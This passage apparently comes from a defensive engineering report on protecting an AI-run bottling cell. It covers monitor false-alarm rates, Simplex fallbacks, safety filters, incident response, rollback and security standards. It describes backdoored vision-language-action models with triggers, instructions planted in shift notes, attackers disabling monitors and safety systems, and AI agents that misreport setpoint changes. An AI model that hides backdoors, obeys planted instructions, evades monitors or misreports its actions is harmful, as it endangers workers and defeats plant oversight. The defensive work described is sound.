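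Two monitors that read the same activations add much less protection than two independent layers, and an intruder who controls the cell computer may be able to disable both. Layering also doesn't help when the detector is the only layer that covers the harm. If nobody checks which product went into which carton, a backdoor that swaps products has to evade only the detector. A barcode reader at the end of the line might then be a better investment than a second monitor.

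### What an alarm is worth

As with any detector of rare attacks, most of a monitor's alarms will be false. Suppose it detects 90% of attacks and falsely stops 4% of normal runs, and one run in 10,000 is under attack. In 10,000 runs, it will stop about 400 normal ones and will probably stop the attacked one. The probability that an alarm signals an attack is

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.04 × 9,999) ≈ 0.002

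or about 0.2%. If each run takes 20 seconds and the packing cell works continuously, it will complete the 10,000 runs in a little over two days, with a false stop about every eight minutes.

A failure monitor can still be worth having. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 runs fail for ordinary reasons and the monitor detects 90% of those failures. It makes 450 useful stops and about 380 false ones. More than half of its alarms come from a real problem, even though almost none come from an attack. Staff can treat a single alarm like any other failed grasp by pausing the arm, looking at the bottle and clearing the problem.

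Alarms from independent monitors can together greatly increase the estimated probability of an attack. With these rates, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.04, or 22.5. A second alarm from an unrelated monitor with the same rates would raise the probability to about 5%, and a third to about 53%. This calculation is valid only if the monitors' false alarms have different causes. Two monitors that use the same camera may both react to the afternoon sun, so the second alarm would add little evidence.

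Other checks, such as verifying the model's hash or comparing command logs, can provide stronger evidence than another monitor. Operators should treat an alarm as a security incident if the model's hash has also changed without explanation, or if a command appears in the robot controller's log but not in the gateway's. The software should therefore save the images, the instruction, the monitor's scores and the model's hash for every alarm.

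An unusual number of alarms can also be a sign of compromise. The plant should expect about four false stops in 100 normal runs. If the runs are independent, 12 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 batches of that size. A dirty lens or a new label could also cause that many stops, so staff should look for what the stopped runs have in common. If they all involved cartons with the same mark, or orders with the same two extra letters, a supervised test with and without that feature could show whether it is a trigger.

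For half of a plant's alarms to come from real attacks at this base rate, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.009%. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 normal runs with no false alarms, far more than the 2,000 that Fu and colleagues ran for each backdoor. A packing cell could complete 33,000 runs in about eight days, so the bottler can first run the detector in the background, recording alarms without stopping the arm, and then use the false-alarm rate it measures to decide whether to let the detector stop production.

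## Stopping the machine safely and returning it to service

When an alarm sounds in the packing cell, equipment has to respond in the first seconds, because the arm can reach a person before an operator has read the message. Over the following hours, people have to find out what happened and decide whether the cell can run again.

### Withdrawing authority without stopping the plant

A plant can take away an AI system's authority to issue commands while the machinery keeps running. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft framework for governing autonomous robots, separates this step from a physical stop. If the assistant requests strange setpoints, the gateway can refuse all its commands while the PLC keeps the tank warm. *ARC-2* calls for an immediate physical response to any collision, breach of a force limit or sudden move outside the approved operating conditions, whatever the other monitors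 show.

Independent safety functions, in this cell the light curtain and the thermostat, should carry out the physical stop so that a compromised VLA can't delay it. The light curtain reacts to a person entering the cell but not to a bottle thrown out of it, and a thrown bottle is the worst outcome on the cell's attack-path map. The safety controller could reduce this risk by measuring the arm's speed with its own sensors and cutting power if it exceeds a limit. A solid screen around the cell would also help.

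### The Simplex design

Engineers often want a more useful response than cutting power. The Simplex design lets a plant use a high-performance controller that nobody can verify, by pairing this untrusted controller with a simple verified fallback and a monitor that selects which of the two runs the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems.

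The fallback only has to keep the system safe. It does not have to do the untrusted controller's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For the arm, the fallback could slow the movement and then hold the arm still. For the tank, it could be the PLC with a fixed setpoint for each product. It should not hold the most recent setpoint, because the attacker may have chosen it.

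The monitor's switching rule is harder to design, and engineers have to work it out for each system. It must act while the fallback can still prevent harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define two sets of states for this purpose. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at that moment. The safe set, C_S, lies inside it and contains states from which the system can stay within the limits indefinitely:

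x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⟹ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

A robot arm two centimetres from a steel post is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set if it is moving too fast to stop in that distance.

Suppose the bottler lets the arm move at 1 m/s to increase production. The brakes slow the arm at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 s. If the arm holds its speed, it travels 0.10 m between checks and another 0.10 m while braking, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at least 0.20 m from the post.

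A hostile controller would not hold its speed. If it accelerates the arm at 5 m/s² until the next check, the arm covers 0.125 m and reaches 1.5 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 0.225 m, for a total of 0.35 m. The general formula is

d = vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

where v is the speed at the last check, Δ the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration the motors can produce and b the braking rate. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same approach in general terms: the designer shrinks the region of recoverable states by a margin based on the fastest possible change during one time step.

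The result is only as accurate as its inputs. If worn brakes slow the arm at 4 m/s², the arm needs 0.41 m to stop in the hostile case, and a monitor that still switches at 0.35 m will act too late. The calculation also leaves out the time the brakes take to engage. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from its model, so the plant should measure the arm's stopping distance regularly.

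In some Simplex designs, such as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller automatically takes over again once the system is safe and stable. This suits a robot that has briefly become unstable, but a compromised VLA would regain control of the arm within seconds and could repeat the attack. In the packing cell, the fallback should keep control until a person resets it. The drawback is that a person must also do this after every mistaken switch to the fallback.

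### Filters that change a command

A safety filter takes over less often than a Simplex monitor. It passes safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest command that keeps the machine in the safe set. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the filter receives the state x and the desired command u_des, and sends the machine the command u_act.

For example, if the arm is 5 cm from the post and the VLA commands it to move towards the post at 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to about 0.37 m/s, the fastest from which the arm can stop in time with the same brakes and checks. The command gateway would have either refused the command or let it through unchanged. A false alarm is much less disruptive with a filter because the arm can keep working.

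Filters of this kind already protect people. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Less than two years earlier, the air force had installed a system that can recover the aircraft without detecting why the pilot has stopped flying. At about the third call, it levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

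The filter also doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so the bottler could replace the VLA without verifying the filter again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter adds confidence but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. For example, a filter that only prevents collisions would still let the arm pack every bottle into the wrong carton.

Filters for VLAs have a further weakness if they rely on a camera, because a patch or planted sentence that misleads the VLA might also mislead the filter. *VLSA* (2025) adds such a filter, which adjusts the VLA's movements to avoid obstacles. A vision-language model identifies the obstacles from the images and the instruction, and depth measurements locate them. This lets the robot avoid objects that nobody listed in advance. In the packing cell, the post and the conveyor never move, so an engineer can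 enter their positions by hand instead.

### Keeping the fallback away from the intruder

An intruder who controls the cell computer can disable any fallback that runs on it. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) explains that early Simplex designs ran the main controller, the fallback and the switching logic as ordinary programs on one machine, so all three depended on the operating system working correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that, even without an intruder, the plant is no longer safe if an operating system fault crashes the fallback or the switching logic.

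Mohan and colleagues put the fallback and the switching logic on a separate chip, so even an intruder with administrator rights on the main computer should be unable to alter them. Their system also times the main control program, whose run time is normally almost constant, and switches to the fallback if that time changes. In tests with a controller balancing an upright pendulum, the system could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds.

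The timing check assumes simple, predictable programs that engineers rarely update and never update remotely. The PLC that heats the tank comes closer to this than the VLA, whose supplier sends updates over the network. The separation itself is useful for both, provided it extends to sensors. If the arm's fallback reads joint positions reported by the compromised robot controller, the intruder can send it false readings that show the arm standing still.

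Stuxnet drove motors at 1,410 Hz and then at 2 Hz, outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 Hz, and hid the change from the operators. A separate device with its own speed sensor and a fixed range could have stopped the motors without recognizing any malware.

Attackers can also target separate safety equipment. A US indictment, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that in 2017 intruders installed malware called Triton on the safety system of a refinery outside the United States. They allegedly designed it to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal, but it caused a fault instead, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. No court has tested these allegations. The security company that investigated the attack also describes the shutdown as inadvertent, and by 2019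 it had found the same attackers in a second facility (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019, *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*).

The refinery was lucky that the failure was safe. Had the malware worked as intended, staff would not have learned that the safety system was disabled until they needed it. After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators of this equipment to remove the physical key that permits reprogramming and to display an alarm whenever the key switch is in programming mode. It also warned against connecting laptops that had been on other networks unless they were cleaned first. The same advice would suit the packing cell, because someone could still connect an infected laptop directly to its safety controller, even though the controller accepts no changes over the network.

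### Protecting people who walk into the cell

ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place protective devices, gives a minimum distance between a device and the danger behind it. In its basic form, the rule is

S = KT + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C an allowance for how far someone can reach before the device responds. The standard uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person. With a total stopping time of 0.5 s, the person covers 0.8 m, so the light curtain must stand at least that far from the arm, plus C.

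*OGAM*, the monitor that follows a VLA's attention, takes at least five seconds to stop a robot, even when it works perfectly. In five seconds the person would cover 8 m, and few factories can leave that much empty floor around each arm. The monitor also misses some failures. It can therefore help protect objects such as bottles, but it can't serve as the safety function that protects people.

An attack can also lengthen T. An arm moving at 1 m/s with the brakes described above stops within 0.3 s if it holds its speed until the next check, and a walking person covers 0.48 m in that time. If a compromised controller accelerates the arm first, stopping takes 0.4 s and the person covers 0.64 m. An engineer who measured the stopping time during normal work would therefore put the light curtain 16 cm too close. The engineer should instead measure it from the highest speed the motors can reach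 before the safety controller intervenes.

### Who decides what

The remaining steps depend on people, who will have little time to argue about their roles during an incident. For the packing cell, the plant could agree on the following division beforehand:

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Stop the arm or the heater | The safety devices, or anyone near a stop button |
| Refuse the AI systems' commands | The gateway, or any operator |
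| Disconnect network links | The shift supervisor, from a list agreed in advance |
| Run the process by hand | The shift supervisor; the plant engineer must agree for the tank |
| Copy evidence | The security lead; the safety lead can overrule |
| Decide whether it was an attack | The security lead and the plant engineer together |
| Restore software and settings | The plant engineer, with a second person checking |
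| Return to service | The plant manager, once the safety and security leads both agree |

Anyone may stop the cell, but restarting it requires several people, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. A second person checks the restoration because the intruder may be using the plant engineer's account. A small bottler may have to give several of these roles to one person, but whoever is responsible for the day's output should not decide whether to restart.

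### Choosing the safe state

Plant operators must decide in advance how each machine should stop. IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it brakes under power and then loses power. In category 2, it brakes and the power stays on.

Cutting power immediately can be dangerous. A gripper that holds bottles by suction will drop them, and an arm that has trapped someone's hand may stay clamped on it. In a chemical plant, cutting power could stop the pump that cools a reaction. The F-16 had no safe way to stop, so its fallback was level flight.

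A category 1 stop would normally be best for the packing arm, because the arm can slow down smoothly and keep hold of the bottle. But the braking may depend on the robot controller, which an intruder may also control. The safety controller should therefore start a timer when it requests the stop and cut the power when the timer runs out, whether or not the arm has stopped.

The tank allows more time. It loses 4,000 watts to the room at 60 °C, as in the earlier heat balance. If it holds 1,000 litres of a watery liquid, cutting the heater's power lowers the temperature by a little over 3 °C in the first hour. If the product thickens below 55 °C, the staff have about an hour and a half to restore heating, so they can switch the heater off first and investigate afterwards. With a much smaller tank, they might have only a few minutes.

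### Isolating the system and running by hand

Isolation stops an intruder from sending further commands and from spreading to other equipment. The supervisor would first disconnect the robot supplier's remote account and the update service, then the plant server that runs the assistant. None of these links keeps the tank warm or supports the safety devices, so staff can cut them without working out the consequences during the incident. But disconnecting the SCADA server removes the operators' screens, so someone must first go to the tank and read the thermometer.

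Software can cut these links faster than people can. In *Cyber-Physical Systems*, Furrer (2025) lists possible automatic responses that include isolating a network node, closing a port, limiting an actuator's range and switching to a slower mode. He considers intervention the riskiest phase of a runtime defence, because a machine's decision then directly affects the physical world. A plant could let software cut the link to the update service automatically and let the supervisor decide whether to cut the link to the SCADA server.

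An intruder's changes remain in place after a system is isolated. For example, a PLC reprogrammed to overheat a tank will keep overheating it after being disconnected from the network.

While the AI systems are offline, staff can pack bottles by hand and set the tank's temperature at a panel beside it. Even under manual control, they need to check the temperature with an independent thermometer, because an intruder may have falsified the displays, as in this year's attacks on exposed PLCs. Manual work takes practice, so a plant that has relied on the assistant for a year should rehearse it before an emergency.

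### Preserving evidence

Restarting a computer may remove an attack along with the evidence needed to identify it. If an intruder altered the model's weights only in memory, switching off the cell computer erases the altered copy, and the next start loads the unaltered file.

The security lead should isolate the computer from the network but leave it switched on until someone has copied its memory. Staff should also copy the PLC's program, the gateway's rules and logs, the recent camera images and the documents the assistant read. A hash of each copy, stored elsewhere, lets investigators show later that nobody has altered the copy. An object in the cell may also be evidence, so staff should photograph the arm's surroundings before tidying up.

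Safety takes priority over preserving the memory. If the only way to release a trapped worker is to cut the power, the memory is lost. Copying the memory can also take hours, and the plant may decide that a minor stoppage does not justify the delay. It should at least save the logs, since it may need to compare this attack with others.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Investigators can narrow down the cause by comparing measurements that an intruder would have had to falsify separately. Suppose a hand-held thermometer shows that the tank is at 71 °C when the product needs 60. The engineer reads the setpoint directly from the PLC and compares it with the logs:

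| PLC's setpoint | Other evidence | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| 71 °C | The gateway logged the assistant's request for 71 | Shift notes, the assistant's model and its software; it may also be an ordinary model error |
| 71 °C | The gateway logged a request for 61 | The link between the gateway and the PLC |
| 71 °C | An operator's change that no operator remembers | The SCADA server and the shared account |
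| 71 °C | No matching entry anywhere | Direct connections to the PLC; other applications on it |
| 60 °C | The tank's sensor reads 60 | The sensor, its wiring or its calibration |
| 60 °C | The tank's sensor reads 71 | The PLC's program, or a stuck heater relay |

Most rows are consistent with either a fault or tampering. A sensor that reads low may be worn, or someone may have tampered with its wiring. Before concluding that it was a fault, the engineer should find positive evidence of one, such as welded relay contacts, because the absence of a known intruder does not rule out tampering.

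The Triton attack shows the risk of restarting a plant too soon. The refinery shut down twice, so it must have restarted after the first shutdown, apparently while the intruders still had access. When a safety system stops a plant for no visible reason, the shutdown looks much like a malfunction.

If the staff cannot tell within a reasonable time whether the system was attacked, they should restore it as if it had been. This means changing passwords and reinstalling software that may have been sound, but missing a real attack would leave the intruder in the system. The plant should also inform its suppliers early, because they may have legal deadlines for reporting an attack.

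### Restoring a known-good version

The plant needs copies of everything it may have to restore, including the model files, the PLC's program, the robot controller's settings and the gateway's rules. The copies should be offline, and their hashes should match the values approved when the plant accepted them. The intruder may have changed something simpler than the model, which people are often tempted to restore alone because it is the least familiar part.

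A known-good version can still have problems, even if the supplier's original model had no backdoor. An old backup of a robot may bring back a software flaw that the owner has since fixed, such as the one in PolyScope's Dashboard Server, so staff should apply the updates before they reconnect the robot to the network. Restoring the model does not undo a prompt injection. Staff have to remove the planted note and any summary of it that the assistant has stored.

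Rollback can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated robot arm whose skills were replaceable software modules. When a new version's behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version succeeded in 79.8% of cases. The simulation is weak evidence of the rate in a factory, but failure in about one case in five is a good reason to rehearse the rollback and have a second plan, such as continuing to pack by hand.

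### Returning to service in stages

The same study offers a pattern for restarting. Qin and colleagues treat each new version as a candidate. The software first checks whether the candidate fits the existing interfaces, rules and recovery procedures. The candidate then runs in an isolated test environment, and after that in shadow mode, where the system evaluates it alongside live operation without giving it control. It takes over only after passing these stages, and then runs under monitoring.

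Over six rounds of upgrades, replacing modules without these stages gave 72.9% task success, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the stages, task success was 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. Shadow mode found 40% of the problems that the isolated tests had missed. Some of the test upgrades were deliberately harmful, but all were new versions arriving through the normal route, so the test did not cover software restored after a break-in.

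In shadow mode, a VLA's choices do not move the arm, so errors that build up from one movement to the next stay hidden. Staff can see them only once the VLA is moving the arm.

The packing cell could return in this order:

1. Staff test the stop button, the light curtain and the thermostat.
2. The restored VLA receives camera images while the arm's power is off, and the engineer compares its choices with recordings from before the incident.
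3. The arm packs empty bottles at reduced speed.
4. It packs real bottles, and staff inspect every carton.
5. The arm returns to full speed. The supplier's remote account stays disabled until the supplier has changed its password.

The protective devices come first because every later step relies on them. To measure a robot's ability to recover, Feng and colleagues suggest introducing faults on purpose and recording how often and how quickly the fallback succeeds. The bottler could do this with the empty bottles, for instance by freezing one camera's image.

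The assistant can return to service separately. It would first answer questions with read-only access, then request setpoint changes for an operator to approve, and finally regain its normal permissions.

The length of each stage depends on how much evidence the plant wants. If the arm completes 300 runs with no failures, the plant can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. At 20 seconds a run, this takes 100 minutes. If the investigation found a suspicious mark or code, some of the runs should include it, in case it triggers a backdoor.

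### A trial of an automated defender

Some companies want AI to handle much of this response. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a test of the Robot Immune System, a product that combines a firewall, hardening and logging with an AI agent that looks for intrusions and contains them. In the test, another AI agent attacked two robots with and without the product.

| Robot | Attacker's success, undefended | Attacker's success, defended | Outcome with the product |
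|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 79% | 14% | Stayed in operation |
| Hookii lawn mower | 75% | 8% | Stopped safely |

Success here means the share of its objectives that the attacker completed. The attacker gained full control of the humanoid and overrode the mower's safety limits and working-area boundary when the product was absent, but achieved neither kind of control in any run with the product.

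The author has a commercial interest in the result. He is affiliated with Alias Robotics, which makes the product, and Kaspersky (2020) names him as the company's founder and chief technology officer. Alias Robotics tells customers in a release note that they will receive an update, so it supplies the product to users. The European Innovation Council lists an EU contribution of almost €2.5 million to the project. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but someone without a stake in the product should repeat the test.

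The trial's design raises other doubts. The paper gives no number of runs, so nobody can calculate how much the percentages might vary by chance. It compares the full product with no added protection, so the AI agent's contribution is unknown. On the mower, the defender separated the robot's message traffic and closed a service that accepted connections without a password. An engineer could do both before the robot leaves the factory. A third set of robots with only the firewall and the hardening would have shown what the agent adds.

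The paper also gives detection times of under 8 seconds for the humanoid and under 12 for the mower, but describes them as illustrative. A walking person covers almost 13 metres in 8 seconds, so even if the times are accurate, the product would not replace a light curtain. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that an AI defender gives attackers something new to attack. He also cites earlier contests in which defending agents fixed 54.3% of flaws while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%. Once the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

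This evidence does not justify letting an AI agent change the packing cell's robot controller during production. The agent could be more useful for raising alarms and making suggestions, with the product's ordinary measures applied first.

### The cost of needless stops

Because most alarms will be false, the cost of responding to them matters. Eide and Holt recommend pairing unreliable alarms with inexpensive responses. A simple calculation supports this. A response is worth its cost if

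pH > R

where p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H the loss that the response would prevent and R the cost of responding.

Suppose an attack would ruin a batch worth $50,000. A 30-second pause to look at the arm costs $5 in lost production, while a full shutdown and investigation costs $20,000. In the earlier example, with one run in 10,000 under attack, a single alarm had a 0.2% chance of being genuine. The expected loss from ignoring it is therefore $100, which justifies the pause but not the shutdown. If only one run in a million is under attack, the expected loss falls to about $1. This is less than the cost of the pause, which is then worthwhile only because it also catches dropped bottles and other ordinary failures.

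However, if a false stop occurs about every eight minutes and each pause lasts 30 seconds, the pauses take up roughly 6% of the cell's time. A filter that slows the arm instead might lose much less time. Stops also cause problems that this figure doesn't include, such as worn brakes and liquid left too long in a half-filled carton line.

The calculation is unsuitable for the light curtain, because the plant has to protect people whether or not doing so pays. When a protective device trips needlessly, the remedy is to find the cause and move a walkway, clean a lens or redesign the cell. Otherwise, workers who lose ten minutes of every hour to a light curtain will eventually look for a way to bypass it.

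## Meeting the security management standards

A customer, an insurer or a regulator may ask the bottler to show that its access limits, monitors and restart rules exist and still work. Several published documents describe how to do this. Some only give advice, but an outside auditor can certify the bottler against others. Those used for certification were largely designed for office computers or conventional control systems, so the auditor has to work out how they apply to a language model that can heat a tank.

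### How a management system standard works

A management system standard sets out how an organization should assess risks, choose controls and check that they work. ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI, share clause numbers and core definitions, so a plant can run one management system for both. The steps below follow the text of ISO/IEC 42001 in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023).

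The organization first sets the scope, which may cover all or only some of its activities. The bottler could include the packing cell, the tank and the plant server. It could also include only its office, in which case the certificate would be valid but would not cover the tank. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read its scope first.

In the risk assessment that follows, the organization decides which risks are acceptable, then estimates the consequences and realistic likelihood of each one. The method should give consistent and comparable results when staff repeat it. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment covering harm to individuals and societies, including harm from foreseeable misuse of the AI system.

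The organization then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it at its current level. It compares its choices with the reference list in Annex A of the standard to check for omissions. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, which also gives the reason for each inclusion or exclusion. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the same document, as Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* shows. Management approves the plan and formally accepts the remaining risk.

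Once the controls are running, they should produce evidence, such as logs, approvals and test results, which an auditor compares with the requirements. Staff can audit their own organization if they are independent of the work being audited, and a customer can audit a supplier. Certification requires an audit by an outside certification body.

A nonconformity is a requirement that has not been met. Suppose the auditor finds that the robot supplier's remote account stayed open after maintenance in June. Closing the account fixes the immediate problem, but the standard also requires corrective action to remove the cause, for example by making every such account expire when the booked work ends.

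Neither standard is a law. A contract or a regulation can still make compliance a condition of doing business.

### Access, logs and changes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 includes most of the ordinary security measures the assistant needs. The list in DeepSeas (2024) has separate controls for privileged access, restricted access to information, secure authentication, logging and clock synchronization. It marks monitoring and configuration management as new in the 2022 edition. Other controls cover system changes, preparing for incidents and collecting evidence afterwards.

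Under these controls, the assistant's account should be able to write only the tank's setpoint, someone should review the gateway's log, and a named person should approve any change to the gateway's temperature range. But the same controls would apply to a payroll program, so they give an auditor no particular reason to ask what the assistant does when a contractor's note contains an instruction.

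ISO/IEC 42001 is more specific about AI systems in operation. The contents list from Standards Australia (2023) includes separate guidance on operating and monitoring an AI system and on recording its events. According to ISMS.online, the control on event logs requires an organization to decide in which phases of the system's life cycle to enable logging. Aviso Consultancy quotes guidance that calls for automatic logging during operation. The logs should help staff check whether the system works as intended and detect when it operates outside its intended conditions.

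The bottler still has to decide how much data to keep. The assistant may make 40 setpoint changes a day, so the plant can store every request, the documents it was based on and the model version. The VLA chooses ten movements a second, or 864,000 in a day of continuous work, and its two cameras produce about 1.7 million images in that time. A reasonable policy would keep all the movements, but only the images from the minutes around an alarm and a random sample of images from normal work.

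iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes a draft standard with more detailed rules on AI system logging. It specifies what to record and which events should trigger an entry, including software errors and outliers. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard this year, but this did not make it compulsory (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2026).

### Attacks that are specific to AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026, after four years of work. It gives guidance on attacks against AI systems, so organizations can follow it but can't be certified against it. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it.

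Several of the threats the standard covers matter to the packing plant. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model, and evasion misleads a model with crafted inputs such as an adversarial patch. The standard also covers prompt injection, output injection, and attacks that steal a model or reveal its training data. One clause deals with how mitigations affect each other. This matters in practice because a filter that removes instructions from the shift notes might also remove a genuine warning about a leaking valve.

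ISO27001security criticizes the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. This is a serious gap for a plant, because the plant engineer's account is one of the most dangerous entries on the attack-path map, and Joo and Kim's agents reported false setpoint changes with no attacker present. ISO27001security also objects to the emphasis on detection, since some controls work against attacks that nobody has noticed, as the thermostat on the tank does.

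The bottler can still make some of the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090 auditable. If it uses the standard as a checklist in its risk assessment and adds tests with planted shift notes to its statement of applicability, an auditor can check whether staff ran those tests. Otherwise, the bottler could ignore the guidance and keep its other certificates.

### Security levels for plant zones

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, developed by the IEC with a committee of the International Society of Automation. Part 2-1 sets requirements for the plant owner's security programme, mostly about policies, procedures and staff. Part 2-4 covers companies that install and maintain the equipment, part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop products, and part 4-2 covers the products themselves.

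Part 3-2 covers risk assessment. The owner divides the plant into zones, connected by the controlled links described earlier, and makes an initial estimate of the risk. If the risk is higher than the owner can tolerate, a detailed assessment of that zone follows, and the owner approves the result, according to a life-cycle guide from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the series. Each zone then receives a target security level for seven foundational requirements:

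1. Identification and authentication of users and devices
2. Control over what each of them may do
3. System integrity
4. Data confidentiality
5. Restricted data flow
6. Timely response to events
7. Availability of resources

The four levels correspond to increasingly capable adversaries. In a summary by Accuenergy, a maker of power meters, level 1 covers mistakes by careless staff and contractors. Level 2 covers an isolated attacker with generic skills, level 3 a group that knows industrial systems, and level 4 a nation state running a long campaign.

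An owner can choose a different level for each requirement and write them as a list of seven numbers. The bottler might choose (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3) for the zone containing the PLC and the robot controller, and (2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 1) for the assistant's server. The server's availability level can be low because the PLC keeps the tank warm when the assistant is offline. Its confidentiality level is higher than the control zone's because the server holds process records that could help an attacker.

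Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* distinguishes the security level an owner wants from the level a product can support. An old PLC, for example, may be unable to authenticate commands at all, and so fall short of the owner's target. The standard then permits a compensating measure, such as the firewall in front of the bottler's PLC.

The security levels are poorly suited to prompt injection. They are based on the idea that more capable attackers require stronger countermeasures, but a contractor with no hacking skill can type a misleading sentence into a shift note. Raising the server from level 2 to level 4 would strengthen the assistant's authentication, but the assistant could still act on that sentence using its own credentials. The series remains useful because its zones and permissions limit the damage, but a high security level does not measure how well the model resists manipulation.

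The IEC describes an international scheme that certifies service providers, development processes, control systems and components, but its description includes no certificate for the owner's security programme under part 2-1. A certified controller can therefore be used in a badly run plant, for example with its default password unchanged.

### Guidance on AI in plants and the unfinished NIST overlays

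The document closest to the bottler's situation is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners in December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether to use it in OT, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. It is voluntary, and nobody can be certified against it.

Several of its recommendations would be easy to check in the packing plant. The agencies want owners to keep an inventory of AI components and whatever depends on them. Logs should distinguish AI systems from ordinary users and machines, as they can here because the assistant has its own service account. Owners should define the conditions for returning a process to conventional automation, test AI systems with simulated attacks, and add AI failures to their incident plans. Contracts should require suppliers to report signs that their AI can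 give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

Two recommendations are harder to apply. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. For the arm, this can only mean that an operator approves the start of each order. The agencies also encourage owners to keep refining models with new plant data, but the tests on SWaT showed that this can train a detector to treat an attack as normal.

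The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly fit office deployments. They direct owners to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, that cover baseline security requirements for AI, how to implement them, and the data supply chain. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical equipment.

NIST is preparing more detailed guidance in the form of overlays, which adapt selected controls from SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular uses. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), lists five proposed uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The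 renaming did not change the documents NIST had already issued.

NIST has published very little of the series. On 20 October, the page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive-model overlay from January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of a general volume and the predictive-model volume by the third US fiscal quarter, which ended in June, but the page listed neither. NIST hopes to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

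| Planned volume | Relevance to the packing plant | Material available |
|---|---|---|
| Overview and method | Explains how to use the others | Partial outline |
| Predictive AI | Prediction model beside SCADA | Outline with 11 sample controls |
| Generative AI | Assistant answering questions | Concept paper only |
| AI developers | Suppliers of the models | Concept paper only |
| AI agents | Assistant changing the setpoint | Concept paper only |

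In its sample control for least privilege, NIST suggests separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model. Under configuration management, the approved baseline would include the model and its data pipeline. NIST warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, so staff should analyse the effect of a change before making it. The outline lists input validation, output filtering and fail-safe procedures as possible additions, but gives no detail on them.

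One of the outline's two examples, predictive maintenance, resembles the bottler's prediction model. However, the outline assumes a moderate-impact system, and a system whose compromise could seriously injure someone may need stricter controls. NIST also states that organizations are not required to use the overlays.

### Which threats the documents cover

The table rates how each document addresses the main threats to the packing plant. "Explicit" means the document names the threat, or something close to it, and offers at least a general measure. "Implied" means a broader control would hinder the attack. "Absent" means no control is aimed at the threat, though other controls may limit the damage. These ratings are judgements, and an explicit mention may be only a sentence long. The NIST overlays are too incomplete to rate.

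| | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27090 | IEC 62443 | CISA principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Certifiable | Certifiable | Guidance | Certifiable in parts | Voluntary guidance |
| Stolen password | Explicit | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Explicit |
| Unpatched software flaw | Explicit | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Explicit |
| Instruction planted in a shift note | Absent | Implied | Explicit | Absent | Explicit |
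| Adversarial patch | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Implied | Explicit |
| Sensor reading altered on the network | Implied | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Explicit |
| Model altered in service | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Implied | Explicit |
| Backdoor planted before delivery | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Implied | Explicit |
| Model error with no attacker | Absent | Explicit | Absent | Absent | Explicit |

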